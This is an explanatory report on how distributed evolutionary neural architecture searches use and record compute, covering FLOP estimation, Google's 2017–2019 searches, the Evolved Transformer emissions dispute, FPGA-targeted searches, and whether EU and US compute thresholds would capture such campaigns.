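# Counting the compute of automated model design campaigns: how distributed evolutionary searches use and record compute, and whether regulatory thresholds could cover them

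## How a search campaign uses compute and how compute is counted

In neural architecture search, software designs neural networks. An engineer who builds a network by hand decides how many layers it has, what operation each layer performs and how the layers connect. A search program makes those choices by generating candidate designs, training them, comparing their scores and building on the best. The method is part of AutoML, the use of automatic search to choose a model's architecture, data processing or training settings. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace the method to the late 1980s and count more than a thousand papers on it in the two years before their survey.

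Training a model takes computing power, or compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A single multiplication of two decimal numbers is one such operation. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written compute thresholds into their rules on AI, so a developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute takes on legal duties. Most of these thresholds count the operations used for one model. They fit automated design campaigns badly, because a campaign may train thousands of small models, each far below any threshold, to settle the design of one larger model.

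### The search loop

In the general form that White and colleagues give, an evolutionary search starts with a random population of architectures and trains each one. The program then picks parents from the population, favouring high scores, and mutates them, for example by swapping one operation for another or adding a layer. It trains the resulting children, adds them to the population and removes the oldest or weakest members. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and the program returns the best architecture found. A common way to pick a parent is the tournament, in which the program draws a handful of architectures at random from the population and takes the best one. The aging variant in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) always removes the oldest architecture, even when it has the highest score.

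*Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team wanted small language models that answer quickly, and let the program arrange three kinds of layer operation in up to three stages. Each cycle produced ten new candidates, which trained in parallel on 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) each. The score was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. One candidate took about two hours on 32 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, or 64 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, busy or not. The team then built two models on the winning pattern and trained both on 4.5 trillion tokens, 450 times as many as each candidate.

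Such short training works only if early scores predict later ones. Fu and colleagues checked this on a set of architectures and found a rank correlation of 88.8% between short-training and full-training scores, which they judged high enough to identify strong designs.

A trial is the training and scoring of one candidate design. A campaign is all the trials run in pursuit of one design goal, plus the compute used to propose and select candidates. Trials run on workers, which are processes on one or more chips. Each worker takes a candidate, trains it, returns a score and takes the next. Workers exchange little more than designs and scores, so the method itself does not require them to be in one large cluster.

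White and colleagues report that early searches that trained thousands of architectures from scratch could take thousands of GPU-days, and most later work tries to reduce that. Some programs start many candidates and stop the poor ones early. Others train a second model, which needs little compute, to predict scores. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses predicted scores for four generations and takes scores from full training only in the fifth, with a cap of 100 or 150 full evaluations. An outsider therefore can't learn much about a search's compute from the number of candidates alone.

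Weight inheritance, in which a new candidate starts from its parent's trained weights, complicates the count further. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a search over synthetic training data, pretraining a fresh network for each of ten candidates takes 150,000 steps in total. Carrying one network over from candidate to candidate reduces the total to 60,000, with 15,000 steps for the first candidate and 5,000 for each later one. Counting only the tenth candidate's own 5,000 steps would leave out the 55,000 earlier steps that also shaped its weights. Summing over the whole campaign avoids this undercount, but it requires a record of every trial.

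### What the budgets limit

Designers usually want the most accurate network that fits on a phone or answers within a given time. White and colleagues write this goal as minimising the error f(a) of an architecture a, subject to limits hᵢ(a) ≤ cᵢ on its other properties.

A parameter budget limits the number of weights a candidate model may have. A hardware budget can limit the candidate's memory use, its latency (the time it takes to respond) or the chip resources it needs. The term can also mean a cap on the total GPU-hours used by the search.

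Parameter and latency limits lead to different designs. Fu and colleagues ran their search once under a latency limit and once under a limit of 500 million parameters. The latency-limited search produced a model with 837 million parameters. The parameter-limited search produced a deeper model with 497 million parameters and more attention layers, which are effective per parameter but slow to run. The two models decoded text in almost the same time.

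A parameter cap and a token cap together limit the compute one trial can use, but they don't limit the number of trials, so the campaign's total compute remains open-ended. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do machine-learning research, limits both the compute per trial and the number of trials. In one task, a candidate may use at most 239.1 million FLOP per token and 44 GiB of memory, and it trains for up to 600 seconds on a single A100. Each search gets 100 experiments. An experiment counts from the moment the chip starts work, even if the run then crashes or the system abandons it. This is a sensible rule for measuring a search's compute, since failed runs also use chip time.

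### Two ways to estimate training compute

Hardware records give one estimate:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds that they run, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the workload achieves. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and because some calculations have to finish before others can start. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, gives 30–50% for large training runs on its methods page, *Estimation*. The page also estimates the compute of ImageGPT, an image model that took about 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100. With a peak of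 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA's H100 reaches close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format puts an estimate off by a factor of about two before any other errors.

The other estimate needs no knowledge of the chips:

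C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula holds for dense transformers, the common language model design that uses every parameter to process every token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much compute, adding another 4 FLOP per parameter per token.

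The formula is approximate but works well for large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, P has to be the number of active parameters. The formula fails for the convolutional networks common in image recognition, which apply the same weights repeatedly across an image. Many architecture searches have designed such networks, and an analyst has to add up their operations layer by layer.

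The rule is also less accurate for very small language models. The starting program in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues has 50.33 million parameters, so 6P predicts 302 million FLOP per token, but they give a figure of 239 million. The gap is probably because small models keep a large share of their parameters in lookup tables for words, which need almost no arithmetic. The program processes 399 million tokens in 600 seconds, which takes about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its chip has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so utilisation is 51%, which shows that a small trial can use a chip efficiently.

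Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a difference of this size matters only when an estimate is close to a threshold.

Experts disagree on whether to count operations or use hardware records. Epoch AI counts operations where it can, because utilisation is often a guess. Erben and colleagues lean towards hardware records for regulation, since these are simple, work for any training method and don't reveal a developer's design. The trade-off is sharper for a search campaign than for a single run. Hardware records cover everything the chips did, including crashes, restarts and evaluation, but they don't show which operations belonged to which trial. The 6PD rule can estimate the compute of each trial separately, if the developer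 logged the parameters and tokens for every trial.

### From one trial to a campaign

Campaign compute is the sum over all trials plus the cost of proposing candidates:

C(campaign) = C(trial 1) + C(trial 2) + … + C(proposing)

The last term is close to zero when a program mutates designs at random, but not when a language model writes the candidates, as in many recent searches. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged searches at IBM Research and found that one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task. A set of 8,000 proposals used 108–309 million tokens. Papers in this field usually compare methods at an equal number of proposals, which on one task gave one method 1.9 times the compute of another. The searches were for scheduling programs and geometric constructions,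 so the figures apply only loosely to network design.

Even so, they allow a rough estimate. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because there is no backward pass. If the proposing model has 100 billion active parameters (an assumption, since developers seldom publish the number) and each proposal takes 39,000 tokens, then 10,000 proposals use about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Whether that is a large share of the campaign's compute depends on how much the trials use. The language model's share of the monetary cost can be noticeable. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) puts the cost of its 17 main runs at $988, including $220 for the language model.

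Published GPU-hour totals leave out different parts of the work, so totals from two papers may not be comparable. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) trained 151 architectures at about 21 GPU-hours each, for a total of 3,171. That total excludes the initial expert designs, the later retraining, and the language model, which received more than two thousand calls per iteration. *GraphIR* (2026) reports the wall-clock time of the whole pipeline on one chip, from generating candidates to evaluating them. That figure includes time spent waiting for a language model's replies, but not the operations that produce them if the model runs on someone else's servers.

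### A worked example

A hypothetical search campaign runs 10,000 trials, each limited to 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens. If every trial reaches both limits, each uses 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The developer then enlarges the winning design to 7 billion parameters and trains it on 140 billion tokens. This is the final training run, which produces the weights of the released model.

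| | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10,000 trials | | | 1.2 × 10²² | 11,100 |
| Final training run | 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 5,400 |

The GPU-hours are based on an assumed peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 30% utilisation. On 64 such chips, the search takes 7.2 days. Using a language model to propose the candidates adds less than 1% to the total compute, based on the token compute given above.

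The final run is the largest single run, but it uses only about half as much compute as the search, so it makes up about a third of the total. Within the search, the largest trial uses one ten-thousandth of the compute.

If the workers sit idle a quarter of the time, waiting for the slowest candidate in each generation or for the next proposal, the reserved GPU-hours rise to about 14,800 while the FLOP stay the same. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, the cost goes from about $20,000 to $26,700. Heim and Koessler (2024) use this rate in *Training Compute Thresholds* and call it rather optimistic. A cloud provider that sees 14,800 reserved GPU-hours and assumes 30% utilisation throughout would estimate 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, a third too much, because utilisation over the whole reservation is 22.5%.

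Whether the search uses more compute than the final run depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The example gives the final model 20 tokens per parameter, but developers of small models now often use far more. The larger Nemotron-Flash model has 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.3 × 10²² FLOP under the 6PD rule. One trial in that search used roughly 3 to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, depending on the estimate, so matching the final run would have taken roughly 1,500 to 2,500 trials, or at least 150 cycles of ten candidates each. Fu and colleagues do not describe a search that large. If the 7-billion-parameter model in the example also trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, its final run would use about 16 times as much compute as the search.

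In this example, the search and final run together use 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/500 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and even further below the figure of 10²⁶ in US rules. But a larger search could use 10²⁵ FLOP in total even if each trial were far below the EU threshold. For example, ten thousand trials of 10²¹ FLOP each (about 3 billion parameters trained on 58 billion tokens) would reach that total.

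### Why regulators count compute, and the question of the unit

Compute appeals to regulators for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned model size and data, and that a compute provider can check it without seeing the design. Because compute rises with a model's cost, a compute threshold also keeps small developers out of scope. Compute also correlates with capability. Research on scaling laws has found that models trained with more compute predict their data better, and better prediction tends to go with stronger performance on other tasks. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability to risk, and they want a threshold to serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

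Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who trains with less of it gets a weaker model, "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". That condition matters for design campaigns, because the purpose of an architecture search is to change the architecture. When Chen and colleagues combined the ideas from their automated searches into one program, its training loss fell from 2.617 to 2.544 at equal FLOP. That was a one-hour run on a small model, and the gain may not carry over to large ones. Still, searches aim for this kind of gain, using compute outside the final run to get a more capable model from the same amount of compute within it.

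Heim and Koessler treat such gains as the natural progress of the field and would count only the main training run. Erben and colleagues would count only the computation that directly updates the released model's weights. They would exclude discarded branches, meaning trained models and experiments whose weights do not end up in the release. Under either rule, the 10,000 trials in the example would add nothing to the compute count.

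The case for leaving the design search out of the count is that a good design is knowledge, which other developers can reuse without repeating the search. The case against is that two developers with identical final runs may have used very different amounts of compute to get there, and a threshold would treat them alike. What gets counted also depends on whether the threshold applies to a run, a model, a project or a company. In the worked example, the largest run is 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model's total is the same, or 1.8 × 10²² FLOP if its design search is included. The project's total adds any earlier unsuccessful searches, and the company's total adds all its other current projects.

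## Google's evolutionary searches and the dispute over what they cost

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Google published several evolutionary searches that were very large for their time. They are now dated, because developers have since found search methods that use less compute, and the models they train have grown by orders of magnitude. But Google documented these searches in detail, and one of them led to a dispute in which an outside estimate of its carbon emissions was 88 times Google's own figure.

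### A thousand networks and 250 workers

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) used a program to design networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The search began with networks that had a single layer and no convolutions, the sliding filters that image recognition usually depends on. These networks performed very badly, but the team chose them so that the search would not benefit from human knowledge of good designs.

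The population held 1,000 networks, and 250 workers on different computers kept repeating four steps:

1. The worker picks two networks at random and compares their accuracy on 5,000 images that the team kept out of training.
2. It removes the less accurate network from the population.
3. It copies the more accurate one and makes one random change to the copy.
4. It trains the copy for 25,600 steps, measures its accuracy and adds it to the population.

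Each training step used 50 images, so a trial made about 28 passes through the 45,000 training images. The random change could insert or remove a convolution, add or remove a connection that skips layers, or alter the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. It could also reset all the weights, or change nothing, in which case the copy trained for longer.

The workers never communicated directly. Each network had its own directory on a shared file system, and the directory's name included the network's state, such as alive, dead or in training. A worker removed a network by renaming its directory. If two workers interfered with each other, the affected one gave up and tried again.

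The team ran the experiment five times. The best network from each run classified 94.1% of the test images correctly on average, and the top network reached 94.6%. It was more accurate than ResNet, a well-known hand-designed network, at 93.4%, but less accurate than DenseNet, the strongest hand-designed network in the comparison, at 96.7%.

### Weight inheritance in practice

A large network can't reach its full accuracy in 25,600 steps, and training every candidate to completion would have made the search far too slow. Real and colleagues solved this with weight inheritance, in which a copy keeps its parent's trained weights in every layer whose shape the mutation doesn't change. If the mutation changes the size of one filter, only that layer starts with new weights. Training therefore accumulates over generations, and the best network at the end of the search is already fully trained. When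 the team switched inheritance off, a run with the same compute reached only 92.2% accuracy.

The search in this campaign produced the finished weights without a separate final training run, so nobody can cleanly divide its compute into design and training. The winner's own trial was only the last stage of training that began with its ancestors. Erben and colleagues favour counting only computation that directly updates the released weights. To apply that rule here, someone would have to trace the winner's ancestors, add up their training compute and leave out all the other networks. Even that sum would be debatable, because most mutations keep some of the parent's weights and discard others. The same question arises under the EU's AI Act.

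Family lines also differ in how much training they have had. A mediocre design can score well because its ancestors happened to get several rounds of extra training without a structural change. Real and colleagues suspected that this was trapping some populations, and in ten experiments they found that resetting every network's weights three times in succession tended to improve the result. An outsider therefore can't infer how much training went into a network from its size or from when it appeared in the search.

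Tracing a lineage is straightforward if the software keeps the right records. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Google and DeepMind that tunes training settings while copying weights from better models to worse ones. For each trial, the system records the settings, the parent trial and the location of its saved starting weights. A function called training replay follows these links from a finished model back to its first ancestor and repeats the whole training sequence, for example on new data. The same links would let Google add up the inherited training. In the 2017 image search, the software frequently deleted the directories of eliminated networks to save space, but some record of them must have survived because the published compute total includes them.

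### How Real and colleagues counted FLOP

For each kind of operation in their software, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication, Real and colleagues worked out the theoretical number of floating-point operations. They ran one training step of a network, noted which operations took place and added up the FLOP. The compute for one network is then

C = Fₜ × Nₜ + Fᵥ × Nᵥ

The compute used for each network is FₜNₜ + FᵥNᵥ, where Fₜ is the FLOP in one training step, Nₜ is the number of steps, Fᵥ is the FLOP needed to process one batch of images when measuring accuracy, and Nᵥ is the number of those batches. The total for every network the search built averaged 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per experiment and came to 4 × 10²⁰ for all five experiments. Real and colleagues quote the best network's accuracy next to the larger figure. That seems right, since picking the best of five results requires running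 all five experiments.

The count leaves out reading and preparing the images, setting up each network and copying data within memory, and Real and colleagues call it a coarse estimate. A control experiment shows how much these omissions can matter. The team turned off selection, so that workers copied and removed networks at random. The control used the same hardware for the same time and reached 87.3% accuracy, but it used 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/450 of a normal experiment. Random search mostly built small networks that trained quickly, so workers spent most of their time on setup. An estimate based only on the hardware, the running time and an assumed utilisation would have been the same for both experiments, so if it were right for the normal search, it would have been about 450 times too high for the control.

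The published total also excludes the team's single run of the search on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, which took another 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It also excludes many experiments that tested population sizes, training lengths and ways of combining two parents, for which the team gave no compute figures.

### The larger search on 450 GPUs

Google's follow-up, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used the aging rule, which removes the oldest network. Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 NVIDIA K40 chips in about seven days, which is about 75,600 GPU-hours, or 3.8 per network. This time a child inherited only its parent's design and trained from scratch. The networks were small, and each trained for 25 passes through CIFAR-10. The team then enlarged the 20 best designs from each experiment and trained them for 600 passes.

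The "FLOPs" that the study reports for its networks are the operations in one forward pass, which measure how fast a finished network runs and not how much compute the search used. A K40 has a peak of about 4.3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30% one experiment used about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team ran five experiments with evolution, five with reinforcement learning (where a second network learns to propose designs) and five with random search. Together, the fifteen experiments come to 300,000 networks and 1.1 million GPU-hours, or roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The team also did runs to tune the evolution and reinforcement learning methods, which the study excluded from its plots to avoid biasing the comparison.

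The largest single run was probably the training of an enlarged version of the winning network on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs. The enlarged network has 469 million parameters and uses 104 billion multiply-add operations per image. Including the backward pass, training once through the data takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the team went through the data 100 times, the run used 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute of one search experiment and less than 2% of the total for all fifteen.

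### Why no worker waits

Both searches were asynchronous, meaning that workers did not have to finish a generation together. A synchronous search trains a whole generation, compares the results and then creates the next one. *Improvement of Computational Performance of Evolutionary AutoML in a Heterogeneous Environment* (Nikitin, Teryoshkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of this kind, in which each generation lasts as long as its slowest candidate. The software limits the delay by dropping candidates that exceed a time limit and by reusing components that it has already trained. Both measures save time but make the compute harder to count, because dropped candidates and the earlier training of reused components also used compute.

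Liang, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2023), of the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, remove the wait with a queue in *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures*. Their test case was a search for networks that write captions for images. At any time, about 300 candidates were either training on up to 200 GPU workers or waiting in the queue. A worker that finished one candidate immediately took the next. As soon as 100 results had come back, the server used them to create 100 new candidates and added those to the queue, without waiting for the other 200 or so to finish. With 200 workers busy, the queue holds 100 candidates at the start of a batch and runs out just as the next 100 arrive.

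The asynchronous search took 130,000 seconds to reach a quality that the generational version reached in 300,000, a speed-up of 2.3 times. Liang and colleagues ran each version only once because of the compute required, so the exact figure is uncertain. They ran ten repeats per setting on two smaller problems. In the design of sorting networks, where evaluation times vary little, the speed-up was 2.2 times. In a logic problem it was 14 times, but the team had added artificial delays modelled on the timings of a real architecture search.

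Asynchronous search also shifts the population towards networks that train quickly, because their results come back sooner and they have more descendants. Liang and colleagues consider this harmless or even useful, since developers usually want such networks.

### A stream of small jobs

An asynchronous campaign uses compute in a steady stream of small jobs. In the 2017 search, each job took between a few seconds and a few hours. The 250 workers never trained one model together, and no job stands out as the run to report. If an experiment lasted four days, a four-hour job would be 1/6,000 of its worker time. A reporting rule based on the largest run would therefore count only a tiny part of the compute, and one based on the final run would count nothing, because that search had no final run.

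The natural figure to report is the campaign's total compute, but the Google studies show that where a campaign begins and ends is partly a matter of choice. The 2017 total could cover one experiment, the five repeats or everything the team ran for the paper, and the largest of these is at least seven times the smallest.

Counting compute also requires someone to keep records. In the system by Liang and colleagues, the server keeps no list of the candidates being trained, and each worker returns its candidate together with the score. The workers were spot instances, spare machines that Amazon rents out and may withdraw at short notice. If Amazon withdrew one partway through a trial, the bill might be the only record of the lost training.

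### The Evolved Transformer and the outside estimate

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes how Google applied evolutionary search to the Transformer. The search started from a population seeded with the existing Transformer and scored candidates on English–German translation. The resulting design matched the translation quality of the large original Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) announced the release of the design, the search space and code for part of the method. Others could use these materials to adopt the design or repeat the approach, but the materials contain no log of the original search.

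Training translation models takes longer than training small image networks, so the team used a method called progressive dynamic hurdles. Every candidate trained briefly, and only those that scored well enough continued. According to details quoted in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), the search covered 15,000 candidates and 979 million training steps. More than 13,000 candidates failed the first hurdle. Giving every candidate the maximum of 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion steps. The team then trained the best 20 designs for 300,000 steps each, which added only 0.6% to the total.

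In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the emissions of this search to draw attention to the environmental impact of language research. From the published number of steps and training speed, they calculated that the search took 32,623 hours on one TPU, Google's own AI chip. They then needed to multiply this by the chip's power consumption, which Google had not published.

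Strubell and colleagues therefore estimated how long the search would take on GPUs. The large version of the original Transformer had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight of NVIDIA's P100 chips. At that speed, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours on eight chips. They multiplied this by 1,515 watts, their estimate of such a system's power based on measurements with a different NVIDIA chip, then by 1.58 for cooling and other overhead in an average data centre, and by the average emissions of US electricity. The result was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including its fuel.

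"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimated that the search would cost $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs and $943,000 to $3.2 million on GPUs. TPUs can be cheaper for such work, but in hindsight the gap of more than twenty times was a warning sign, because it suggests that the two estimates describe different workloads.

### Where the factor of 88 came from

Patterson and colleagues, a team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, that included all three designers of the Evolved Transformer, recalculated the figure with internal data. Their result was 3.2 tonnes. The gap breaks down as follows:

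| Cause | Outside estimate | Actual search | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model in each trial | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 |
| Batch size per training step | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Hardware, as work per unit of energy | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3 |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 0.43 kg | 0.43 kg | 1.0 |

The errors in model size and batch size, which together account for a factor of 18.7, come from the same misunderstanding. The Google team had searched on a proxy task, a smaller version of the real one that needed less compute, and enlarged only the winning designs. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every trial used the full-size model and the full batch.

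The energy mix explains none of the gap, because Google's data centre in Georgia drew on a grid about as dirty as the US average. Patterson and colleagues calculate that a rerun in Iowa, counting Google's clean-energy purchases, would emit only 0.6 tonnes, 476 times less than the outside estimate. That rerun is hypothetical, so the figure isn't a substitute for the measured difference.

Google had an interest in a low number, and outsiders can't check its power measurements. They can check the factor of 18.7, because it rests on the model size and batch size that So and colleagues had published, although Patterson and colleagues concede that this information was scattered over several subsections. Most of the gap therefore came from misreading a public document. Secrecy contributed indirectly, since Strubell and colleagues would not have needed the GPU conversion if the TPU's power consumption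 had been public. Strubell and colleagues were also modelling an average US data centre, so the last three rows of the table reflect a different scenario more than a mistake. Patterson and colleagues make the same distinction, and put the error at 18.7 times for an average organisation and 88 times for Google.

### The same error measured in FLOP

A compute threshold counts operations, not electricity or cooling. The outside scenario amounts to 2.2 million P100 hours. Patterson and colleagues measured 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second for the large Transformer on that chip, which gives 5.3 × 10²² FLOP. By their figures, the actual search ran on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days and used 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The scenario therefore overestimates FLOP by about 18 times, much less than the 88-fold overestimate of emissions but still enough to put a campaign on the wrong side of a threshold.

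An outsider who had spotted the proxy task could have come much closer to Google's compute figure. The models in the search had about 64 million parameters. If the batch size of 4,096 is in tokens, the 6PD rule gives 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per step and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for all 979 million steps, about half of Google's figure. Strubell and colleagues' TPU-hours needed no correction, and Patterson and colleagues give almost the same number, 32,633. But that number also follows exactly from the published step count and speed, so it may not be an independent check against Google's logs.

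To estimate a search's compute, then, an outsider needs the number of steps and the size of the model and batch in a typical trial. Google had published all of these, but a developer that treats its search as a trade secret would not. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, report that outside estimates for papers that omitted their emissions have been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. The FLOP errors behind these emissions errors may be smaller, as they were here.

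*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* also reports a count of the compute used in one of Strubell and colleagues' own earlier projects, a program that analyses sentence structure. They worked from the project's logs, so they did not have to guess the model size or hardware. Over 172 days they had run 4,789 jobs, the shortest of which crashed after three minutes and the longest of which took nine days. The jobs used 239,942 GPU-hours in total, about 2,000 times the 120 hours needed to train one model.

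Such counts remain hard to verify. Patterson and colleagues write that Google was extending an internal tracking tool to record energy use, but that readers will have no way to check what papers claim about preliminary training. They suggest that developers publish enough detail about the final run for others to check it, and that researchers find rules of thumb for estimating the rest. In another Google search, exploration took roughly as much computation as the final training, but this single ratio is a weak basis for a rule of thumb because the searches in this section differ so much from one another.

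### One model's cost or many?

The popular press also misreported the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model. Patterson and colleagues object that developers search once per problem area and then reuse the design. They compare the search to designing an efficient light bulb with supercomputer simulations, whose emissions nobody would add to every bulb's.

In their own figures, the search's compute looks large or small depending on which model it is compared with. The search used about 280 times as much compute as training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer, which takes 1.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Google later used the design for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, whose training took 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, or 38 times as much as the search. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the better design saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in Meena's training alone, fifteen times what the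 search had emitted.

The light-bulb argument is reasonable for carbon accounting, which aims to avoid counting the same emissions against every product. It is weaker for a threshold meant to identify capable models, because Meena benefited from the search whether or not anyone counted the search's compute in Meena's total. Counting it would have made little difference here, since the search used only 2.6% as much compute as Meena's training.

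### How search costs have changed

The compute needed for architecture search fell quickly after 2019, mainly because researchers stopped training every candidate separately. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes the main methods. One is to build a supernet, a single large network that contains all the candidate operations, and select among them during training. Another is to remove unpromising options before the search begins.

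*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of a supernet search at about $1,250 on eight NVIDIA V100 chips, and that of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000 on 200 TPUs. The Evolved Transformer search needed about 874 times as many training steps. The $150,000 figure is close to the upper TPU estimate by Strubell and colleagues, so it does not include their GPU error. *AutoTrans* (2020) puts the GPU time of the Evolved Transformer search at 1,000 times that of its own search. Because the Evolved Transformer search ran on TPUs, that comparison must involve a conversion, and the dispute shows how wrong such conversions can be.

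Supernets also make compute easier to count. All candidates share one set of weights and train together, so the search is close to a single run with a beginning, an end and a FLOP total.

Evolutionary searches that train each candidate separately are still run, and their trials have become much larger. An average trial in the Evolved Transformer search used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A trial in NVIDIA's 2025 Nemotron-Flash search used 3 to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 150 to 250 times as much. Between 60 and 100 such trials use as much compute as the entire Evolved Transformer search, which was an example of extravagant computing in its day but used less than 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

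## Searches under parameter and hardware limits, and the records they leave

Google's evolutionary searches mainly optimized for accuracy. A search that designs a network for a small or very fast device also limits the finished network's parameters or hardware use, but this does not limit the compute used in the search.

SNAC-Pack is free software that designs networks for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Weitz, Demler and colleagues (2026) describe the software and two searches they ran with it in *SNAC-Pack 2.0*. One was for a network for the Large Hadron Collider that has to sort jets (sprays of particles from a collision) into five classes in less than a microsecond. The other was for a network that reads the state of a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer.

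### How SNAC-Pack searches

An FPGA has fixed numbers of arithmetic blocks, memory blocks, lookup tables for logic, and flip-flops, which store single bits. A design can fit easily within one of these limits and exceed another, so SNAC-Pack searches for good compromises instead of a single best score. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front.

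The search uses NSGA-II, a common evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. It sorts the population into successive fronts and keeps the designs in the best ones. Within a front it favours designs that have few close neighbours, which keeps the compromises varied. NSGA-II runs inside Optuna, an open-source library for automatic tuning. Each trial has four steps:

1. The program picks the number of layers, their widths, the learning rate and other settings.
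2. A worker builds the network, trains it for five passes through the data and measures its accuracy on data kept out of training.
3. A surrogate model predicts what share of each FPGA component the network would occupy and how many clock cycles it would need.
4. The worker writes one number per objective to a database.

The surrogate matters because synthesis, which compiles a network into an FPGA circuit, can take minutes to hours per candidate. SNAC-Pack's surrogate, rule4ml, was trained on networks that researchers had already synthesised, and one of its predictors comes from a project with more than 680,000 synthesised networks. That computation happened before either search, so neither search's trial count includes it.

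Workers can run on any number of machines and, as in Google's 2017 search, coordinate only through shared storage, in this case a single SQLite database file. When the search ends, a second stage compresses selected designs. It stores their weights at lower precision and repeatedly removes a fifth of the remaining weights, retraining after each cut. The team synthesises the result only after this stage.

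### What the two searches used and found

| | Jets | Qubit readout |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 500 | 500 |
| Chips | one A100 | ten A100s |
| Search | 6 hours | 3 hours per chip |
| Compression stage | 8 hours | 1.5 hours per chip |
| Total GPU-hours | 14 | 45 |

The number of trials is a poor guide to compute, even when searches use the same software. Both searches ran 500 trials, but one took 6 GPU-hours and the other 30. In the jet case, the compression stage, which the trial count does not include, took longer than the search.

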